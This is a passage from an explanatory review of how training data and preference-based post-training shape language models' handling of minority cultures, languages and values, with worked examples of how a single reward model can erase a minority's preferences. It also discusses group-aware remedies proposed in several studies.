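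Jain and Chopra also gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions. Its accuracy on questions about the same region varied with the language they were asked in. Adding random characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but the choice of characters made no significant difference, so the effect of language is more than sensitivity to small changes in wording. Translation errors could still explain part of the effect. Jain and Chopra suspect that the result depends on how much text about each culture exists in each language, but they did not measure that amount.

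Naous and Xu tested two cultures in two languages, which helps to separate these effects. If Arabic steered models toward Arab culture, the models should have preferred Arab names more often in Arabic than in English. They preferred them less often in Arabic, perhaps because the ambiguity of Arab names outweighed any such effect.

Statistical controls are another option. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* (2026) analysed over 300 experiments in which models learned to recognise positive and negative opinions in one language and then applied that skill to another. Transfer was worse between more distant cultures even after the researchers controlled for other factors, and they interpret this as a structural barrier separate from any shortage of data. But very different cultures often have very different languages too, and a regression can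 only control for differences that researchers have measured.

### Who wrote the text

A count of mentions gives a tourist's blog post about a festival the same weight as an account by someone who grew up with it. A culture can therefore be mentioned often in the training text but described mainly by outsiders.

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content of 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. The location labels record which place a text is about, not where it came from. In English web text, 8.3% of the cultural texts with a location were about India, but Indians did not necessarily write them. Coverage can be uneven within a language. In Spanish, 31.5% of such texts were about Spain and 13.5% were about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people.

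The main finding was that post-training data contains much less cultural content than pretraining data. The model labelled 65% of the web documents as cultural, but only 12% of the prompts in a popular dataset for teaching models to follow instructions and under 1% in one for teaching reasoning. The true difference is probably smaller, because Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web documents but only the prompts of the post-training examples, and longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. They also gave smaller languages more weight in the web sample than they have in real pretraining data. In most languages, the model's cultural labels agreed only moderately with those of most human annotators, and in Traditional Chinese the agreement was close to chance.

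Some evidence suggests that it matters who produces the data. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Jinnai in which models learned a community's everyday moral judgments more accurately from data that its own members had labelled. Members of a community also seem to write about their culture more. In the Aya Dataset, which volunteers around the world wrote for training models, 68% of the prompts were cultural. Deas and colleagues found that much of the apparent African American English in a web collection was imitation. Their finding suggests similar caution about cultural text, although they studied only dialect.

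*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) makes the more basic objection that facts and categories such as nationality or religion cannot fully capture culture, because people live it out in daily interactions and relationships. On this view, a perfect list of Japanese dishes would still leave out much of what a Japanese dinner is. Counting training texts by who wrote them would not solve this, but it would show whose descriptions a model had learned from.

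### Changing the text and retraining

Most of these studies compare items that already differ in frequency, so they cannot show what would happen if the training text changed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the erasure of cultures and languages among the open problems of AI research and call for causal studies that connect training choices to how well models handle culture. They want to predict, before a model's release, which communities it will misrepresent. They warn that a model does not necessarily reproduce the proportions in its data. For instance, an image generator may show women in a profession at a different rate than its training images do.

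*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* comes close to such a causal study. The researchers trained their English model on the Persian text described earlier, which never mentions the test subjects, and on several other versions of the same web collection. They tested each resulting model in Persian on 500 facts, 114 of them about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were close to the right one.

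| Persian training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full collection | 46.6% |
| Unrelated sentences removed at random (7.8% of the text) | 47.2% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed (0.6%) | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention the subject removed (8.5%) | 32.4% |
| Sentences that mention the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% |

The facts were the same in every row, so their difficulty cannot explain the differences. Removing text at random did no harm, so the 14-point loss after removing every sentence about the subjects came from missing content rather than a smaller collection, which makes it a scarcity effect in the strict sense.

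The last rows of the table also show the limits of simple counts. The model still gave many correct answers after the researchers removed only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. They think it had inferred these facts from neighbouring sentences, which a count of sentences naming both would miss. With neutral replacements, the text still contained the subjects' names, but the model did even worse than with no mention of them. Repetitive filler may be part of the reason, but mentions that contain no information clearly help little.

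The results for Persian culture are less certain. Persian-related subjects occurred a median of 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 for subjects known worldwide. After the Persian sentences about both kinds of subject were removed, the model could still answer in Persian 41.5% of the worldwide facts it knew in English, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. Scarcity in English is a likely reason, but the model knew only about 24 of the Persian-related facts in English, so the 25.0% is about six correct answers. The researchers argue that the Persian-related facts were not harder in themselves, since the English-only model did about equally well on both kinds. But that model had not learned Persian and was mostly guessing, so its results could hardly have revealed a difference in difficulty.

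Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia and then continued its training separately in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian. They did each continued run twice, once with each sentence next to its translation and once with the same sentences scattered. The difference between the two runs indicates how much knowledge crossed between languages. Knowledge of all four cultures passed into English. Knowledge from English clearly helped in Korean and Chinese, but much less in Tibetan and Mongolian.

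Frequency may explain the difference. Facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as common per document in the Tibetan text as in the English text, while facts about Han Chinese culture were about equally common in both. A model could therefore learn little about Tibetan culture from the English text. The facts that did transfer from English appeared in the English text 9.0 times on average, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested. But these were small effects in a weak model. In Korean, its accuracy stayed between about 23% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary how often each fact appeared, so the link with frequency remains a correlation.

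Sahu and colleagues changed the share of cultural text in post-training by taking a model that could already follow instructions and training it further on only the cultural part of an instruction collection, about 475,000 examples. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5.0 on mathematics. The examples came from 50,000 English prompts that the researchers had translated into 66 languages, so most of the text was not written by the communities that speak those languages. The results therefore leave open whether more cultural text would help.

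In a second experiment, the researchers kept all the examples and added labels for features such as culture, location and subject. Scores rose by 8.0 points on social norms and 6.0 on a test of social bias, compared with training on the same examples without labels. The score on everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1.0. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere's own summary of the research, omits this drop. The two experiments started from different models, so their gains are not directly comparable. But the amount of cultural text stayed the same within the second experiment, so its gains must have come from the labels.

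## Minority values and languages after post-training

A group can be well covered in a model's pretraining text and still be rare in its post-training data. Researchers study the effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. Both versions have the same tokenizer and pretraining text, so these can't explain a difference between the versions.

### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet made this comparison for six families of open-weight models. They used MultiBLiMP, the agreement test mentioned earlier, which checks whether a model gives the correct sentence of a pair the higher probability. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text they have in Common Crawl:

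| Tokens of web text | Languages | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 | 3.34 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 | 3.92 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 | 4.21 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 | 2.78 | 18% |

The last column divides the loss by the accuracy above 50%, the score expected from guessing. By this measure, the smallest languages lose the most. They lose the fewest points, but that comparison is misleading because they have fewer points to lose. A model at 65%, for example, is only about 15 points above guessing. Chen and Jumelet make the same correction. For the largest Gemma 3 model, they found losses ranging from 7.1% in the largest languages to 20.6% in the smallest. They had to leave out 12 languages in which Gemma 3 did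 no better than guessing before post-training, because the test cannot detect a loss there.

Sentence pairs that a model had only narrowly got right were the most likely to go wrong after post-training. But among pairs with equal margins, the odds of this happening were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the smallest languages as in the largest. Pairs testing rare grammatical forms were also more likely to go wrong. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of the pairs that test the dual, a form for exactly two things, compared with 11.7% of those that test the third person.

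A shortage of post-training data in small languages would explain this pattern, but Chen and Jumelet could not test that because the developers do not document their post-training. Post-training need not cause large losses. TinyAya, a small model that Cohere designed for many languages, lost only 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, while Gemma 4 lost 30.9%.

Part of the loss may also come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences but put the same sentences into a chat format for the post-trained models. When they instead asked the models which of two sentences was correct, average accuracy was 70.1% before post-training and 69.6% after. Base models are bad at answering questions, so this comparison could hide a real loss. Still, people who use these models through chat may notice less of a decline than the table suggests.

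### Dialects, languages and national opinions

Post-training also teaches skills that base models lack, and some groups benefit more than others. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, at different stages of training. In one task, a model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

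Before post-training, the models guessed about 5% to 8% of the words in any dialect. After post-training, one model gained 36.3 percentage points in American English, 27.9 in Nigerian English and 20.3 in Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

The base models could hardly do the task, so the small initial gap does not mean that they understood the dialects equally well. Low scores can hide a difference, as with near-chance grammar scores. Post-training may therefore have exposed an existing gap as well as created a new one. The conversations also differed between dialects, unlike in the paired tests that revealed dialect bias in reward models.

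Post-training usually improved reading comprehension in nine languages and never made it significantly worse, although the developers mainly targeted English. Results for answering questions about a passage were mixed. The Tülu model improved in most languages, while the Zephyr model got worse in six of the nine. About 13% of Tülu's training examples were in languages other than English, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. Tülu got worse in Bengali, for which it had only 71 training examples.

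This looks like a scarcity effect within post-training, and it looks fairly easy to fix if 13% is enough to help most languages. But Ryan and colleagues compared finished models, which also differed in other ways, and did not retrain any of them with more Bengali.

They also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion on a measure of similarity. After post-training, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. They also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. The other models showed similar trends.

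### At which stage values change

Post-training usually has two steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, often through a reward model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how each step affects a model's values. At many points during training, they asked small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

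Most of the change came early in fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the examples. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Fine-tuning a Llama model on it raised the model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. In another dataset, Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and fine-tuning on it made the same model more supportive. Both datasets were created to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

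Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by 27 points with one training method. They think the changes were small mainly because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed mostly in style.

To test this, they used a language model to write new pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When these data favoured supportive answers on immigration, the DPO method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. A third method, PPO, had no effect at its usual settings because it penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

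Ryan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affected dialect performance far more than preference training did. They examined a reward model whose ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with that of American survey respondents. The language model trained with it did not adopt this ranking, perhaps because questions about countries rarely came up in training. A bias in a reward model therefore does not always reach the model that people use. When a group's values are missing, the example answers used in fine-tuning may be a better place to start than the comparisons used in preference training. But all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and developers may now rely more on preference training.

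### How one reward can erase a minority

When the answers being compared do differ in values, a single reward model has another problem. Suppose that 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9, and 20% belong to a group that prefers answer 2 with probability 0.9. The reward model receives only the pooled results, in which answer 1 wins with probability

$$p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

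Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores,

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 1.05$$

Training then increases the language model's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and the penalty has weight $w$, the best it can do is

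$$\frac{\text{probability of answer 1}}{\text{probability of answer 2}} = e^{(r_1 - r_2)/w}$$

With $w = 0.1$, this ratio is about 35,000. A fifth of the raters prefer answer 2, but the model almost never gives it. With $w = 1$, the model would give answer 2 in 26% of cases. Developers therefore partly determine how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer by setting the penalty.

As in the earlier example of a 90% majority, adding more raters in the same proportions would not help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 would only shrink the standard error of the 0.74 estimate from about 0.014 to about 0.0014.

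If half of the raters come from each group, the pooled preference becomes 0.5, the score difference becomes zero, and the model gives each answer half the time. This is a big improvement for the minority, but the model now represents neither group, since each prefers its own answer 90% of the time.

The earlier equation for the scarcity effect works poorly here because it assumes that a group's error depends only on that group's data. Extra comparisons from the minority reduce its own error but raise the majority's. When both groups supply equal numbers of comparisons, the gap between their errors disappears, as it would if scarcity were the only cause, but half of all answers are still wrong for the person who receives them. This remaining error is a design artefact of using one score for everyone.

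### From two groups to a general result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, generalise this example. Write $p_m$ and $p_s$ for the probabilities that the majority and the small group prefer answer 1, and $\eta$ for the small group's share of the raters. The pooled preference then differs from the small group's own by

$$p - p_s = (1-\eta)(p_m - p_s)$$

In the example, that is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, while the pooled preference differs from the majority's by only 0.16. The number of comparisons does not appear in the formula. A group fares worse if it is small or its preferences are unusual.

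Chakraborty and colleagues prove a similar lower bound, which they call an impossibility result, on how much worse the final model is for a group than a model trained for that group alone. The proof assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the group differs more from some reference group than any other group does. The bound is zero when everyone agrees, and it does not show that a shared model will serve a minority badly on every question.

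In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes, and Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups. They then measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
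| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority had already fallen to the level of guessing. At 10:1, it was clearly below that level, so the model was favouring answers that the minority disliked. With equal numbers, accuracy was about 69% for both groups, rather than 50% as in the worked example, so the simulated groups must have agreed on many of the answers.

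### What comparisons cannot reveal

The reward model in these examples has no information about which group a rater belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Borda count is also a voting rule, so training a reward model on many people's comparisons amounts to holding an election, and raters, like voters, can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

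In their main example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes, and that mentioning the grants raises their satisfaction by 10 points each and lowers everyone else's by 1 point. On average, mentioning the grants raises satisfaction by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points. But an answer that mentions them loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

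The comparisons show which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The ranking is still correct if the differences between people behave like random noise that affects every answer equally, but that is unlikely for questions that divide people by income or religion.

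This proof assumes that raters always pick the answer they like better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that raters are less consistent when their preferences are weak, so the results contain some information about strength. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with a parameter $\beta$ for how consistently they follow their preferences. Gölz and colleagues define the *distortion* of a training method as

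$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each person makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many people take part. Suppose that someone with the strongest possible preference still picks the wrong answer 1% of the time. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is 43% of the achievable average utility.

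Some utility is lost because weak preferences count for too much. With $\beta = 4.6$, a person whose utilities differ by 1 picks the better answer 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. A person whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks it 61% of the time, 11 points above chance. The second preference is a tenth as strong but has more than a fifth of the effect. Suppose that 19% of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, while 81% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The two answers are then chosen almost equally often, although A's average utility is 2.3 times B's.

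Training with a single reward model does worse than this limit. When $\beta$ is large, its distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the model must stay close to its starting point. The exponential result depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the starting model would rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when raters compare the model's own typical answers, as they often do in practice.

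Gölz and colleagues prove that another method, *Nash learning*, reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. But low distortion guarantees only a good average utility, which does not protect a minority. In the 80/20 example, answer 1 wins 74% of comparisons, so Nash learning would choose it too. If both groups feel equally strongly, answer 1 also has the highest average utility. They acknowledge that a high average is not enough for a diverse population.

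### When the candidate answers are all alike

These results assume that raters see answers that differ in ways they care about. Without such differences, even a perfect rule for combining preferences lacks the data it needs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the preference of raters who want religious comfort never enters the data.

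Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies that expressed different values. Some replies were more traditional and others more secular, and some stressed security and others self-expression. People within each country differed widely. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The models' range included only 41% of the participants' scores.

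Developers often get candidate answers by sampling one model several times. On average, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one stressing security 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could express these values but usually did not by default.

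They also tested whether varied candidates help models learn minority values. They created three sets of candidate answers to prompts from an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary candidates, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than the original models did, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With varied candidates from a single model, models trained by fine-tuning or preference training beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

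GPT-4o chose the training answers and judged the results, so the models may have partly learned GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer. That would not explain the difference between the sets, because the judge was the same for all of them. The prompts and the preferences to be learned were also the same, so the difference must have come from the variety of the answers. Like Bhatia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that a model learns little about values from more comparisons if the answers all express the same values.

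They used the varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The comparisons are in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, all widely spoken, and about two-thirds are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same answers. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country, which suggests that collecting such data for many more countries would be expensive.

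### Remedies and their costs

Here is what several remedies would do in the 80/20 example, with the same penalty weight of 0.1:

| Method | Majority gets its preferred answer | Minority gets its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, raters 80/20 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| One reward, raters 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| One model, trained for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% |
| A separate reward for each group | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

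Chakraborty and colleagues propose the method in the third row. They sort raters into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and repeatedly adjust the language model to please whichever group is worst off. This works best when one answer can satisfy everyone, and does no better than balancing the raters when groups want opposite things. In a test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method made them both positive and short.

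With the larger model, they scored answers to 50 prompts by how often GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's answers. On one set of preferences, their method won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. A single reward model trained with a 10:1 ratio of raters won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the new method seems to have had equal numbers of raters from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained at 1:1, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. The remaining differences are small for 50 prompts. The method also has to identify the worst-off group, which requires putting the groups' rewards on a common scale that preference comparisons alone do not provide.

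In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the work of Gölz and colleagues so that a model can give different answers to different people. Their method takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and learns how to serve each combination of memberships. They prove that every group on the list gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model can move far enough from its starting point to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

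They tested this on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees, using groups based on age, gender and expertise, among others. Each person contributed one comparison to the training data, and the researchers used the full ratings to calculate distortion. They did the same with ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which came from a Claude model playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group:

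| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than if everyone had received a coffee at random. This is some of the clearest evidence from human ratings that optimising for a whole population can harm particular groups. The group-aware method was only slightly better than no training for the worst-served group, at least when the choice was between four coffees.

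The method requires information about which groups a person belongs to, both in training and in use. Users may not want to disclose this, and inferring it from their dialect could bring in the stereotypes described earlier. The researchers also have to choose the groups in advance, so a minority they leave out gets no protection of its own.

Small groups need more data as well. A group's error depends on its share of the raters multiplied by the total number of comparisons, so a group that makes up 1% of raters needs about ten times as many total comparisons as one that makes up 10% to reach the same accuracy. More data in the same proportions did not help a minority under a single reward, but it does help once the rule treats groups separately, and having too little data then becomes the main obstacle. A developer who collects more comparisons before changing the rule may therefore see no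 benefit and wrongly conclude that data was never a problem.

When the groups are unknown, a reward model can still detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, without labeling which was which. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. Developers can treat a low value as a warning that people are judging by different standards. But the test mixed two sets of instructions rather than two communities, and the method cannot identify who disagrees or why.

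### When one standard is better

Giving every group the answer it prefers can be a mistake. Two of the six answers about the sky were factually wrong. Few of the simulated raters liked them best, but if a group had preferred them, the group-aware method would have learned to give that group a false answer. On questions of fact, a minority needs a model that is accurate about its language, history and customs, by the same standard of truth that applies to everyone else.

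In the study by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of the test prompts, which were designed to trick models. A model trained only on harmlessness did so on 3.7%. A method that treated people who want harmful help as just another group would give them the helpfulness-only reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences, which would help the low-income students, could be dangerous if it means catering to the people with the most extreme views.

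A single answer can sometimes serve most people, even on questions of value. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants' scores clustered around the balanced replies, although many people in every country were far from the middle. A balanced answer about immigration policy may be acceptable to people on both sides, and it does not tell them only what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend releasing models that promote only one set of values.

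The case for a shared standard is weakest when an answer affects only the person who asked. Giving one grieving user a religious reply does not prevent another from getting a secular one. A developer whose model gives both users the secular reply is still choosing between their values, even if the choice was only a side effect of which candidate answers the raters saw.
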